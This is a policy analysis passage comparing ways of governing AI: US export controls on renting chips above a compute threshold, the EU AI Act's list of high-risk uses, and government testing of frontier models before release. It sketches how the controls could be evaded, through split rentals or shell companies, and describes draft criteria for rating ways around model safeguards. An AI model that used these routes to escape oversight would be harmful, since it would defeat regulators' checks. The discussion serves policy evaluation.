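The threshold allows substantial training runs. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which together score about 32 million, and reported using 2.8 million hours of chip time. On 757 chips the same job would take about five months instead of two. The threshold is a much greater obstacle for larger models. At 40% of their advertised speed, which is common in practice, 757 H100s would need about 13 months to train a model that takes 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years for one that takes 10²⁶.

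The rule is fairly well designed to prevent the training of the very largest models, but it is weak against the training of models that would have been impressive two years ago. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed amount of computing power will produce better models, so BIS will have to lower the threshold to keep the same effect. A Chinese company might also rent computing power from several unconnected data centres, each below the limit. Training one model across them would be slow, but the work of answering users' questions would be easy to divide.

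The control continues after the sale. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". American officials will consider applications case by case. This goes further than the January rule on sales to China (Federal Register, 2026), which required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

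The exemption for commercial recommender systems depends only on use. Under this control, a Chinese shopping company would not need a licence to rent 5,000 chips in Brazil to choose which products its customers see, but would need one to train a language model on the same chips. The distinction is sensible because the Bureau of Industry and Security fears that advanced models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

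Checking the distinction will be hard. A cloud company often cannot see what its customers compute, and many customers would refuse to let it look. It might notice that thousands of chips are working on one job for weeks, which suggests that a customer is training a model, but the model could be a recommender, and large recommenders now use some of the same techniques as language models. The cloud company will therefore probably rely on a written promise from the customer. A customer that breaks the promise takes a legal risk, as does a cloud company that ignores obvious signs of it. That risk may be enough to deter a large company with a reputation and a long contract, but it would be much less effective against a shell company that expects to exist for six months.

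### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act regulates many systems by their intended use. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that uses the same model to summarise sales reports is not. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible.

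The Act has a useful answer to the problem of general-purpose models. A company that turns a model sold for office work into a system for ranking applicants takes on the supplier's duties, so the original developer does not have to foresee every use. Enforcement is also easier than in export control, because a regulator can visit an employer or a bank in the EU and ask for records.

A list of uses can still fall behind. The Commission must consider every year whether Annex III needs changes. It can add a use by delegated act, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area requires new legislation. Chatbots that act as companions for lonely people, for example, do not obviously belong to any of the eight, although they may affect their users more than a system that sorts school applications.

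The list also leaves out most of what worries export officials. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Annex III has no entry for cyberattacks. The list therefore cannot address a foreign intelligence service's use of a European model.

Annex III has been law since 2024, but the main duties attached to it were not due to apply until 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready, and the Parliament and the member governments backed a delay. The duties will therefore probably not apply until the end of 2027, more than six years after the Commission proposed the list.

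To apply a list of AI uses, regulators have to know which uses cause harm and which companies have adopted them, but not how a model works or how much computation went into it. This approach suits harms such as unfair hiring, which build up over many decisions and which a court can partly put right, but it is poorly suited to a single catastrophic misuse, because the damage may be done before regulators learn of the use.

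### Testing models before release

Governments can also test what a model can do before it is released to the public. An executive order of 2 June 2026, issued ten days before the letter to Anthropic, aims to do this. Under its framework, developers may give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to HSF Kramer, the reviews concentrate on cyber capabilities and other national security concerns, and officials are to develop benchmarks for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

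Testing what a model can do avoids some of the problems with categories. Officials who worry that a model can break into networks can have it try in a closed environment instead of guessing from its training compute. They could then look closely at a small model that does well and let a large one that does badly go ahead. But someone still has to decide which abilities to test and what score is alarming, and that takes far more knowledge of attacks and rival models than counting training operations does.

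A test may also miss some of what a model can do. A model that fails with a simple prompt may succeed with better instructions, more time or access to other software. Passing a test therefore proves that a model has a capability, but a model may fail only because the testers did not try hard enough.

For models like Fable 5, officials have to judge the safeguards as well. Anthropic said that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before the launch. Three days after release, officials decided that a new finding justified withdrawing the model. Testers with thirty days cannot anticipate everything that later users will try, so a government that relies on testing also needs a plan for problems found after release.

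Such a plan would include a scale for how bad a failure is. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has begun drafting one with four criteria: how much a way around the safeguards lets attackers do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. Under the first criterion, a failure that only gives users what weaker models already offer would score low. If both sides had accepted such a scale in June, they could at least have argued about a score. However, the companies writing the scale would themselves benefit from lenient scores.

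The framework is voluntary, but companies have reason to take part. S&P Global reports that Kessler warned Congress in testimony that BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer stayed outside the framework. By then, OpenAI had limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Anthropic has promised earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests.

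As of late June, the government had still not published the framework's procedures, standards or definitions, according to HSF Kramer. A transistor exporter can check a product's data sheet against the threshold, then redesign the product or apply for a licence. Without published standards, an AI developer cannot know whether the next letter will be about its model, even if it hands the model over a month early and answers every question.
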